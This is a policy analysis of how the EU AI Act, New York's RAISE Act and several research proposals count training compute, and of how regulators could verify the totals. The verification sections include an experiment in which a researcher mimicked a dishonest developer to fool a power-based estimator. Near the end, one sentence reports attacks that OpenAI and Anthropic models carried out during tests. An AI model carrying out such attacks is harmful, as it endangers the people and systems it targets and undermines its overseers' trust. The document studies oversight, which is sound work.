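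The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a distilled model only if its compute cost was more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Its definition of distillation covered using either a larger model or its output to train a smaller model "with similar capabilities", according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law-firm commentary. The definition therefore included training on either the larger model's text or its probabilities.

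The version of the bill that the legislature passed applied only to "large developers", which had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Opponents, however, concentrated on the $5 million figure for distilled models. The AI Alliance, which campaigned against it, described the bill's obligations as applying to developers that spent more than this on a distilled model. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) gives the example of a start-up with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation and then has to write safety protocols for catastrophic harms. That start-up could not have spent $100 million on compute, so it would not have been a large developer, even if its model met the definition of a frontier model.

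The clause also left open whether a model's compute cost includes the cost of generating its training data with a parent model. At Heim and Koessler's price, training the 30-billion-parameter model in the example would cost about $2.5 million, and generating its data would cost another $2.8 million. The model would reach the $5 million threshold only if both costs counted.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act with the clause still in it, after agreeing with legislators to amend the Act in 2026. Before the amendment, the National Law Review expected the revised law to keep distilled models in the definition of a frontier model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment replaced the compute-based test for large developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million and reduced the penalties. Those changes would not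 by themselves remove distilled models from the definition, but neither account confirms that the final text kept the clause. The revenue test further weakens Burgher Gray's objection, because the start-up it describes would earn far less than $500 million a year.

### Whether the parent's training should count

Casper and colleagues make the main argument for counting the compute used to train a parent model, meaning one whose outputs help train another model. If it weren't counted, developers could put most of a project's compute into the parent and report only the compute used to train the final model. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which its developer trained partly on the outputs of the more powerful DeepSeek-R1. The widely quoted $6 million cost of V3 excludes the cost of training R1.

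Their exemption for free, openly available resources would cover some parent models. Anyone can use such a model, so it gives no developer a special advantage, and records of how it was built are often poor. To stop developers from using the exemption to leave their own work out of the total, they suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer released openly in about the six months before the new project began.

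The argument is strongest where the law would not otherwise cover the parent model. EU law might cover the parent even if the company kept it for internal use. Recital 97 excludes some purely internal models from the Act's duties, but it also provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A parent trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would be presumed to have systemic risk, so the Commission could argue that its developer already has duties for it. Those duties would not automatically extend to the smaller model, which might be the only one the public can use.

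Counting the parent in full would give high totals even to small models with narrow uses. A developer could use the 2 × 10^26 FLOP parent to train a tiny model that only sorts customer emails, and its total would be higher than that of most frontier models of a few years ago. If the developer made ten such models, each total would include the same 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Dividing the parent's compute among them would avoid counting it ten times, but the total of a model already on the market would then fall whenever the developer made another. A rule would also need to cover parents that themselves learned from an earlier parent.

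The effect of distillation on compute thresholds depends largely on how close a distilled model comes to its parent's performance. The best-known figure, which Epoch AI cites, is for DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its parent's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Both models predate modern chatbots and did a much narrower range of tasks, so the 97% figure is weak evidence about today's frontier models. Erben and colleagues cite a later study in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on school mathematics problems after training on synthetic data, with only about 2% more compute. They add that small models still seem less flexible than larger ones across subjects.

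More recent practice shows that developers value distillation, but not how much of the parent's ability the smaller model keeps. Meta used its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, to train the small and medium-sized ones. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that distillation was becoming standard among leading developers, mainly because smaller models are faster and cheaper to run. That would be a good reason to distil even if the smaller model were clearly weaker. To justify counting the parent's compute in full, a regulator would want comparisons between recent frontier models and their parents on a wide range of tasks, including the dangerous ones the law is meant to address.

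The RAISE Act's approach needs less of this evidence because it uses the parent model only to decide whether a smaller model deserves attention, without changing the smaller model's own compute total. But it still depends on whether the two models have "similar capabilities", and a smaller model may match its parent in mathematics while falling well short in biology. A developer can know before training that it will use a parent model, but it has to test the finished model to find out how similar the two are.

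## Failed runs, experiments and discarded versions

Developers also use compute on experiments and failed runs. Unlike a parent model, whose outputs help train the new model, this work contributes only better decisions about how to train it. In the few cases with published figures, it used several times as much compute as the final runs.

Developers train small models in scaling experiments to predict what will work at full size, and each experiment takes little compute. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, so a thousand such runs would total about 1% of the EU's threshold. Together, experiments use an amount of compute comparable to a final run only if there are a great many of them or some are large.

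A full-size run can also fail, and the developer may abandon it and start again. More often, only part of a run goes wrong. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. If training becomes unstable, they resume from an earlier checkpoint, perhaps with different data, and lose only the work done since. A developer may also train several versions in parallel from one checkpoint, each with different settings, and keep the best.

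### How the published rules treat this work

The Frontier Model Forum leaves "discarded versions or branches" out of training compute because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues would also count only the final training run. They compare discarded experiments to earlier published research, which informs a new model without adding to its total.

The European Commission excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as failed experiments in generating synthetic data and exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques. It also excludes purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations.

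The Commission's April 2025 draft used timing instead. It excluded research, smaller test runs and the tuning of training settings because developers did them before the large pre-training run. That left it unclear whether to count later experiments, such as those that prepare for reinforcement learning. The final test applies at any stage, but it requires knowing how an experiment's results influenced the model. The final guidelines still mention timing once, in their definition of the large pre-training run. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) quotes that definition, which says the run may follow "smaller experimental training runs". The definition is little help with an abandoned full-size run.

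Casper and colleagues would count discarded branches, for the same reason they would count recomputation. They are less certain about basic research, and they accept that some cases will remain ambiguous. A company's research is never completely separate from its products.

The table shows how each set of rules applies. Where a document has no explicit rule, the entry gives the most natural reading of its general principle.

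| | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | Excluded | Counted if part of the project; basic research unclear | Excluded | Excluded if only humans learn from them |
| Abandoned full-size run | Excluded | Counted | Excluded | Excluded if only humans learn from it |
| Rolled-back segment | Probably excluded | Counted | Probably excluded | Unclear, probably excluded |
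| Parallel versions not kept | Excluded | Counted | Excluded, with possible exceptions | Unclear |

Under another Forum rule, a developer that keeps several variants of one model above a threshold would report only the best of them in a set period, such as six months. The developer may judge for itself which is best, so a widely used variant could go unreported.

### Whether experiments should count

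One argument for leaving experiments out is that counting them can give different totals for models with the same capabilities. Suppose two developers each train the same model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, but one used another 4 × 10^25 FLOP on experiments to find the training method, and the other read about it in a paper. Counting experiments would give totals of 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the first developer's model and 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the second's. And if an experiment informed five later models, a regulator would have to count it five times or divide its compute among them arbitrarily.

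The objection is that experiments reduce the compute needed for the final run. Suppose a developer could train a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP using its existing methods, but instead uses 3 × 10^25 on research that reduces the final run to 8 × 10^24. The project has used nearly twice as much compute, but the reported total is now below the EU's threshold. The count therefore understates the compute used to develop the capability, and a threshold gives developers another reason to move compute from training into research. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds push developers towards techniques that use less compute.

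The objection is right about how much compute development takes, but counting experiments would not solve the problem for a law concerned with capability. A developer that copied the more efficient method would still have an equally capable model and a low total. A count that includes experiments is a better measure of how much research a company has done than of what its model can do.

### How much compute goes into experiments

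The best-known estimate is Epoch AI's for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch started from press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute, and that the accounts spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, so it estimated $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and $5 billion of research and development (R&D) compute in total.

Epoch then estimated the cost of the final runs for models that OpenAI released or announced from about the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low values gives about $130 million and multiplying the high values gives about $1.2 billion, though all three are unlikely to be at the same extreme. For the other models, Epoch estimated training compute and converted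 it into dollars. Denain and Wu estimated that all the final runs together cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute spending.

The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. If the accounts spread research costs over three years rather than the two Epoch assumes, R&D compute would be $6 billion and the final runs' share about 8%. Even the highest figure for GPT-4.5 is less than a quarter of the $5 billion. So the finding that final runs took a minority of the spending is fairly secure, but the exact share is uncertain.

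Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the video models gives about 12%, which is too low because the total still includes research spending on them. Z.ai's share may be too high, since the company disclosed fees for outside computing services but not spending on its own hardware.

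Besides experiments, the rest of the spending included synthetic data generation, some of which the European Commission counts, and training models that the companies never released. The exclusion for human lessons could therefore cover at most the remaining 90% at OpenAI.

These shares also measure spending, not operations. Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Suppose final runs take 10% of spending and average 40% utilisation, while all other work averages 20% utilisation. Final runs would then account for about 18% of operations, and counting everything would multiply the total by 5.5 instead of ten. If the other work averaged only 10% utilisation, the multiplier would be about three.

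The final runs for the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 took about 18% of the model's total chip-hours. That is in the same range as the companies' spending shares, though the institute is much smaller than OpenAI. Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI's R&D compute spending would rise to about $9 billion in 2025, but the projection does not show how OpenAI divided that spending.

### Rolled-back segments and abandoned runs

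Suppose a developer used 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP for the training that led to its finished model, and another 6 × 10^23 FLOP for training it discarded when it rolled back to an earlier checkpoint. Counting the discarded training would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put the developer over a 10^25 threshold.

The European Commission's annex does not mention rollbacks. Its design-based formula multiplies the operations in a full pass by the number of passes "made during training", which, taken literally, includes passes whose updates were later erased. But its general rule covers compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the erased updates are not in the surviving parameters. The general rule seems the better guide, because the formula only estimates the quantity that the rule defines.

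The hardware method includes the erased segment unless the developer subtracts those hours. If only the hardware figure included the segment, the averaging rule from Erben and colleagues would leave about half of the extra 6% in the reported total. This would rarely matter, since the Commission's 30% tolerance is much larger than most rollbacks are likely to be.

If a developer reuses parameters from an abandoned run, the Commission counts the compute used to train them toward the new model's total. Suppose a developer abandons a run after 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If it starts again from random parameters and uses 7 × 10^24, the new model's total is 7 × 10^24. If it instead starts from a checkpoint saved at 5 × 10^24 and uses another 7 × 10^24, the total is 1.2 × 10^25, and only the last 10^24 FLOP of the abandoned run is excluded.

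### Parallel versions and reused outputs

Versions of a model trained in parallel are harder to classify under the Commission's rules. The annex counts discarded synthetic samples because the developer needed them to find the best ones, and the same reasoning could apply to a developer that trains four versions and keeps one. But if researchers compare the four and choose, the three rejected versions have arguably contributed only a lesson learnt by humans, so their compute would not count. If each version takes 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, the two readings differ by 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

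Erben and colleagues generally exclude rejected versions, but they count work that prepares training inputs suited to the model's current state, such as choosing data according to its current performance. A developer might briefly train several copies of the current checkpoint to decide which data to use next, then discard them. Training those copies could still count under this rule.

A discarded version can also generate training data for its successor. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters using 8 × 10^24 FLOP and decides not to release it. The model generates 2 trillion tokens of private training text, which takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer then uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a new model from scratch, partly on that text.

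Erben and colleagues would count only the 9 × 10^24, because other models could reuse the text. The European Commission would add the compute used to generate the text, for a total of 9.4 × 10^24. The exemption for parent models probably covers the discarded model's training. The developer could not exclude that training as a lesson learnt by humans, because the discarded model's text went directly into the new model. Casper and colleagues would count everything, for a total of 1.74 × 10^25.

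The Frontier Model Forum's brief has no rule on synthetic data. Its wording still excludes the compute used to train the discarded model, but its reason for the exclusion is much weaker here because the new model has learned from text the discarded model generated.

### Experiments run by AI agents

The Commission's exclusion covers experiments that contribute "only through lessons learnt by humans". But an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with little supervision) could design an experiment, read the results and change the settings for the main run without any person learning anything from it. On a literal reading, the exclusion would not apply, and the compute would count under the general rule.

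This could change a model's status. Suppose a final run takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the experiments behind it take 3 × 10^25. If agents run a fifth of those experiments and act on the results without anyone reading them, the total doubles to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

A developer could reply that the exclusion is meant for knowledge that influences training without entering the model's parameters, whoever acquired it. The same experiment would lead to the same settings and finished model whether a person or an agent read the results. The annex also presents its exclusions as examples and allows for the list to change as technology evolves, so a developer could argue for a similar exclusion for agents.

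The annex does not mention AI agents, so the question is open. The literal reading follows the text more closely, but a developer could easily avoid it by having a researcher read a summary of each experiment. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, each case needs its own assessment. The problem arises only under the Commission's wording, since the other three sets of rules do not depend on who learned from the experiment. However, if the developer trains the new model on the agents' reports or code, the agents' work has produced synthetic data and is no longer just an experiment.

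### Records that would settle these cases

Developers usually have the information to classify this work, though it may be spread across several systems. The software that assigns jobs to chips records how long each experiment ran and on how many chips. If a run was abandoned, the configuration of its successor shows whether the new run started from random parameters or from a saved checkpoint. Training logs show when a rollback happened, which checkpoint the developer restored and how many tokens the model had processed since that checkpoint.

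For parallel versions, the developer would need the test results used to choose between them and any script that merged them. A record of where each part of the training data came from would reveal text written by a discarded model. For agent-run experiments, the agents' logs and the training code's change history could link a result to a change in settings and show whether a person approved that change, but could not easily show whether that person had learned anything.

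None of the rules specifically requires developers to keep all of these records. Erben and colleagues ask for the model's design, utilisation and chip allocations in each training phase. This information would help to check the final run but not to trace a discarded one. The itemised report from Casper and colleagues is closer to what is needed, because it describes the purpose of each activity and shows how the developer calculated the compute it used.

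The Commission can also demand documentation from developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests to developers of general-purpose models on 29 August 2026. The requests concerned safety, security, transparency and copyright, with no reported questions about discarded compute.

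## What only developers can see and what outsiders can check

Almost all the facts needed to count training compute are in the developer's records. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters have been published) can count the parameters and see how many the model uses for each token. They cannot tell from the download how many tokens the developer trained on, how many rollouts it discarded, or which other model generated part of the data. If a model is available only through a paid service, outsiders cannot even count its parameters.

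| Fact | Use in the count | Who may have it besides the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | Design formula, and the cost of each rollout | Anyone, if the weights are public |
| Training tokens | Design formula | Nobody, unless the developer publishes the number |
| Chips and hours | Hardware method | The cloud company, if the developer rents its chips |
| Utilisation | Hardware method | The cloud company, roughly, from data on cluster activity |
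| Rollout volumes | Compute used in reinforcement learning | Nobody |
| Synthetic-data logs | Compute used to generate training data | The seller or the parent model's owner, if the data came from outside |
| Ancestry of weights | Compute inherited from earlier models | The earlier developer, for its own part of the training |

Erben and colleagues expect developers to guard utilisation figures less closely than a model's design or dataset size. Hardware records are still awkward to hand over, because something fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips. The researchers therefore suggest that regulators accept averages instead of a log for every chip. Averages do not show which jobs the chips were running, so a regulator would have to take the developer's word for what belonged to the training run.

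The study's own evidence has the same limits. Erben and colleagues write that they had little information about AI companies' internal processes and based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with company employees. They also think they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. Other researchers cannot check those conversations, and the employees' companies may have to follow any rules that result. The study's arithmetic does not depend on this evidence, but its account of when developers know their compute totals probably does.

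### What developers publish

Few developers report training compute, and those that do often don't explain how they calculated it. Disclosure in 2025 and 2026 has varied widely. The Allen Institute gave chip-hours for most stages of Olmo 3, and DeepSeek published V4-Pro's active parameters and training tokens, which are enough to estimate its pre-training compute. OpenAI published no total for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed what they spent on research and development compute, which is only a rough guide to the number of operations.

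Erben and colleagues use Meta's Llama 3 paper as an example of the documentation a regulator might want, but note that it lacks complete information about the training data and a specific training timeline.

EU law also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission has confirmed that they must use its template. The Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* says the summary should be comprehensive "instead of technically detailed". The summary helps copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work. A list of datasets is not much help in counting compute, which requires the number of tokens and how many times the model went through them.

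### Estimates from outside

Epoch AI sorts its estimates by how much it had to guess. It expects a "confident" estimate to be within a factor of three of the true figure, a "likely" one within a factor of ten and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. Each range should contain the true figure 90% of the time. For an estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the ranges are:

- Confident: 10^25 to 9 × 10^25
- Likely: 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26
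- Speculative: 9.7 × 10^23 to 9.3 × 10^26

Only the confident estimate places the model's training compute between the EU's threshold and the 10^26 used in US state laws. Under the speculative estimate, the total could be a tenth of the EU's threshold or nine times the US threshold.

GPT-4 is in the speculative group because Epoch had to rely on second-hand reports of how long OpenAI trained it and on what hardware. An estimate for a closed model released in 2026 would have the same weakness if the developer kept the model's size, chips and training time secret. Ranking two models by training compute can be easier to support than estimating the total for either. For example, Epoch could argue that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 without knowing either total.

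When a developer has published almost nothing, Epoch AI can still estimate compute from test scores. It collects results on many tests for models with known training compute. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, then uses the curve to find how much compute would normally produce the score of the model in question. It also leaves out some results to see whether the estimates hold up, and considers what is known about the developer's chips. For the leading models of 2024, it fitted the curves only to models trained about as efficiently as Llama 3 or more so.

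A regulator could use the same relationship to look for false reports. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute and spot-checking some that are clearly below the threshold. But a high score doesn't prove that a developer under-reported. Reasoning training raised the scores of o1 and R1-Zero far more than the extra compute would suggest, and distillation can have a similar effect, so the check would flag honest developers with efficient methods. It would also miss models that score badly on the chosen tests, whether by accident or by design. A regulator could use the check to decide which developers to question, but not to determine a model's total compute.

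### When a developer knows it will cross a threshold

The developer can calculate its total long before anyone else can estimate it. Erben and colleagues identify six points at which its knowledge improves:

| Point | Timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Approximate size and the most compute available |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | The design, a rough parameter count and the amount of data |
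| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | A tested design and settings |
| Commitment of resources to pre-training | Days to 2 weeks before | The final configuration and the chips set aside |
| Start of training | Day 0 | Actual use, as measured |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | The final total |

The study recommends that developers notify the regulator at the fourth point, when the estimate is reliable but most of the compute is still unused. It gives three lead times for this point: days to two weeks in the table, one to three weeks in the text of the summary, and three to four weeks in the summary's list of recommendations. The longest figure overlaps with the scaling experiments, when the plan can still change, so the table's figure fits the study's reasoning best.

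The difference matters because the EU's two-week deadline for notifying the Commission starts when the developer knows its model will cross the threshold. If the developer knows four weeks before training begins, it must notify the Commission at least two weeks before the start. If it knows three days before, the deadline falls on the eleventh day of training, when a two-month run would be nearly a fifth complete.

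The European Commission tells developers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run, because they plan the run and reserve chips in advance. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the developer reached it. With the 30% tolerance, the true total in that example could be from 1.6 to 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues also want developers to report the model's design, expected utilisation, chip allocations, and shortest and longest planned duration at this stage. Further reports would follow after training and when the model is final. A regulator could recalculate the total from those details, but might not be able to from the single figure and description of the method that the Commission requires.

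The Commission may learn more from developers that contest their classification. The guidelines strongly advise these developers to provide the number of parameters and training examples, the training techniques, and any actual or forecast test results. A developer that accepts the classification can leave most of this out of its notification.

If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the developer. Developers that released models before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply with the Act, so the Commission may have to wait for information about some older models.

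### Comparing a developer's own figures

The easiest check is to compare the hardware and design estimates for the same run. Honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. When the gap falls between those figures, the regulator can only ask for an explanation. If the developer supplied the figures for both estimates, their agreement proves little.

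The regulator could make a third estimate from energy use. The AI Act already requires a model's documentation to include its known or estimated energy consumption. Figures from Epoch AI allow a rough conversion between chip-hours and energy. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, the rest of the server adds 82%, and cooling and other data centre needs add 8% on top of that, for a total of about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 30.84 million chip-hours that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B would have used about 42 gigawatt-hours.

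A regulator that knew only the energy used could calculate the chip-hours from it. Assuming utilisation of 30% to 50%, it would get 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10^25. Chips do not always draw their maximum power, so the conversion would tend to give too few chip-hours.

The source of the energy figure matters more than the conversion. A developer may have estimated its energy use by multiplying its chip-hours by a standard wattage, in which case the regulator learns nothing beyond the chip-hours. A reading from an electricity meter would be better evidence, but a meter for a whole data centre also records the electricity used by every other job running there.

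### Measuring a run from its power use

A 2026 experiment tested whether an inspector who could read a machine's sensors, but not the developer's code, could estimate the operations in a training run. The researcher used a machine with two Nvidia V100 chips, an older type that developers once used for frontier models. Two chips cannot train a modern language model, so the researcher used a script to build small models and train them on random tokens. The researcher varied model size, text length and other settings to produce 91 workloads, then kept the 88 that used both chips more than 80% of the time on average.

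The estimator started from the energy the chips used and subtracted whatever had not gone into arithmetic:

operations ≈ (E − a × M − b × L − P × t) ÷ e

E is the energy used above the idle level, M is the data moved to and from memory, L is the data sent between the two chips, and t is the running time. The other four values are constants: the energy needed to move data to and from memory (a), the energy needed to move it between chips (b), the fixed overhead power (P) and the energy per operation (e). To find them, the researcher needed workloads with known operation totals. Software calculated those totals from the sizes of the tables of numbers being multiplied.

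The researcher ran each workload ten times. They fitted the constants on a random two-thirds of the workloads and tested the estimator on the rest, then repeated the split 200 times. The median error was 15.1%. Using power alone, without the two data measurements, reduced it to 12.9%. A small neural network that used all the measurements reduced it to 10.4%, slightly above the researcher's target of less than 10%.

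These median errors are well within the Commission's 30% tolerance, but half the workloads had larger errors. The result for power alone may be the most useful in practice, because an inspector could install power meters more easily than equipment to monitor the links between chips.

The researcher then acted as a dishonest developer would, altering the workloads to mislead the estimator without using more than twice the normal chip time. The strongest approach raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. An error of that size would make a run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP look like 9.4 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold. The neural network was the most accurate version on ordinary workloads but also the easiest to mislead. In a separate test, the program that detects when a run starts and ends counted one run as several, which is a serious fault because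 a threshold applies to the whole run.

The experiment is a useful first test, but it differs greatly from an inspection of a real data centre. One person played both sides, so the attacker knew more about the estimator than a real developer might. Nobody showed that the altered settings could train a useful model. All the runs used 16-bit arithmetic and imitated pre-training, so the results do not show how well the method would work at lower precision or on rollouts. The measurements also came from the machine's own software, and the test's rules forbade tampering with them.

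Power readings can show roughly how many operations a developer's chips performed. Even perfect readings would not show whether those operations trained the final model, generated synthetic data or went into a failed experiment, so an inspector would need the developer's records to apply any treaty rule that treats these uses differently.

### Cloud records, clusters and whistleblowers

A cloud company's records are better evidence than a second estimate from the developer, because they come from a different source. If a customer had tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks, it was probably training a large model. Multiplying the chips' combined peak speed by the time and an assumed utilisation gives an upper limit on the training compute, because the customer may have used some of that time for other work.

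The main obstacles to using cloud companies' records are legal. Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and that the Commission's authority to demand cloud companies' data is unclear. They suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud company for records to support its reported total. This would help honest developers show that their totals are accurate, but put little pressure on dishonest ones. The records are also weaker evidence when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same corporate group. A determined developer might also split its work so that no single cloud company saw all of it.

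These checks apply only to training runs that the regulator already knows about. To find undeclared runs, governments could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. They could also keep a map of large clusters, using public announcements, chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images or energy data.

A map of computing clusters shows who could train a large model, but not who has. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips. A single training run using all of them at 40% utilisation would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 20 hours and 10^26 in a little over eight days. When a company has that many chips, outsiders can infer almost nothing from the size of its cluster about which of its models are above a threshold.

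Employees may be the only people who can reveal facts that leave no trace outside the company, such as the true number of discarded rollouts or an undisclosed parent model. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, has launched a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But an employee has to know the relevant facts, recognise that they matter and be willing to report them. If one employee knows about the rollouts and another about the synthetic data, neither may realise that the compute total is wrong.

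Erben and colleagues also discuss chips that would log their own activity for inspectors. In principle, these could reveal false totals and undeclared runs. But the technology did not yet exist in 2025, and a full system would need governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers to cooperate.

### What the European Commission has asked for

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand technical documentation, evaluate models, order corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can also evaluate models before release and restrict access to them (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). An evaluation could supply test results for estimating a model's training compute from its performance, though it would not reveal the compute itself.

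The power to request information is more directly useful. The European Union's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) lets the Commission request the documentation that developers must keep and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. Even for models below 10^25, that documentation includes the compute used for training, the training time and the energy consumption. The Commission can therefore ask a developer to justify its claim that a total is under the threshold.

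Many open-weight models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk. A developer that estimates such a model is below the threshold may therefore have no official record of its training compute to hand over. The Commission could still request the compute figure as additional information. It could also count the model's parameters itself, but it would have to get the number of training tokens from the developer.

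The European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025) limits requests for the items in its standard documentation form when developers follow the EU's voluntary code of practice. The AI Office must give its legal basis and purpose, and may ask only for items strictly necessary for its work at the time. It must also keep the answers confidential, so a compute figure that reaches the Commission will not necessarily reach independent researchers. The Commission warns that developers who do not follow the code may receive more requests.

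Mondaq dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 29 August 2026, while Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, gives 24 August. The security questions also covered independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The questions about copyright and training data went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and links the requests to attacks their models carried out during tests. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which notes that a request is not a finding that a company broke the law.

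None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute, so there is no public sign that the Commission has used its new powers to check a developer's total. Mätzler writes that the requests show the AI Office expects developers to have checked whether their models count as general-purpose and whether they pose systemic risk. Both checks normally begin with a compute estimate, so the subject may still have come up. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, which suggests that the AI Office had already decided which companies belonged in that group.

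A developer might also have to defend its compute figure years after training, using whatever logs it had kept. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limitation period for fines, up to a maximum of ten years.

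## Which firms each counting convention favours

Suppose the work behind a developer's new model uses the compute shown below. The figures are invented and are in units of 10^24 FLOP. The synthetic data is private text that the parent model generated for the new one.

| Work | Compute | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Reinforcement learning updates | 0.6 | 7.8 |
| Rollouts | 0.8 | 8.6 |
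| Private synthetic data | 2.0 | 10.6 |
| A failed run | 3.0 | 13.6 |
| Experiments | 10.0 | 23.6 |
| Training the parent model | 30.0 | 53.6 |

Erben and colleagues would count the rollouts but not the synthetic data, for a total of 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission would count both, for 1.06 × 10^25, and Casper and colleagues would count everything, for 5.36 × 10^25. The Frontier Model Forum has no explicit rule for rollouts or synthetic data, so its total could be anywhere from 7.8 × 10^24 to 1.06 × 10^25. The same model could fall above or below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, depending on the convention.

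The Commission's 30% tolerance could also put this model on either side of the threshold. An estimate of 8.2 × 10^24 would be accurate enough for a true total of 1.06 × 10^25, as long as the developer honestly believed it.

### The same model from four developers

Leaving a kind of work out of the total helps the firms that do the most of it. Suppose four developers make equally good models with the same final training, but get their data and methods in different ways:

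| Developer | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains its own parent model | 8.6 | 10.6 | 53.6 |
| Buys the synthetic text from another company | 8.6 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| Uses a free public dataset of synthetic text | 8.6 | 8.6 | 21.6 |
| Buys the text and copies a published training method | 8.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 |

The first three developers each have a failed run and do their own experiments, while the fourth needs neither. The last column assumes that a firm buying text counts the queries it pays for but not the seller's earlier training of the parent model. This is the natural reading of Casper and colleagues, who would count compute from a developer's own activities, purchases and partnerships.

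Excluding parent models and experiments helps the first developer most. Large companies that train smaller models from their own biggest one are in this position, as Meta was with Llama 4. Counting everything favours imitators, because the developer that copies a published method has a total only a fifth as large as the first developer's.

Denain and Wu's spending figures give a rough idea of how much companies gain when only final training runs count. If operations were proportional to spending, which probably overstates the effect, counting all research and development would multiply OpenAI's total by about ten, Z.ai's by eight and MiniMax's by four. OpenAI gains most in proportion, but a lower total makes no difference for a model that is far above the threshold anyway.

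The exclusion makes a legal difference mainly to developers with smaller final runs. If everything counted, a company with OpenAI's ratio would reach 10^25 FLOP with a final run of 9.6 × 10^23, and one with MiniMax's ratio would need a final run of about 2.3 × 10^24. The exclusion therefore reduces large developers' totals the most, but it is more likely to let mid-sized developers avoid the duties altogether.

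The exemption for public synthetic data brings only the third developer below the threshold. It helps open developers, such as the Allen Institute, that publish their synthetic data anyway, and small firms that cannot afford to generate their own. The Commission's guidelines do not specify when the data must be made public, so a developer might try to keep the data from competitors until its model is finished.

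### Low precision and sparse designs

Each of the four sets of rules either counts operations equally at every precision or leaves the question open. An alternative is to give low-precision operations less weight. If an 8-bit operation counted as half an operation, and the developer of the invented model did all its pre-training in 8-bit arithmetic, the Commission's total would fall from 10.6 to 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

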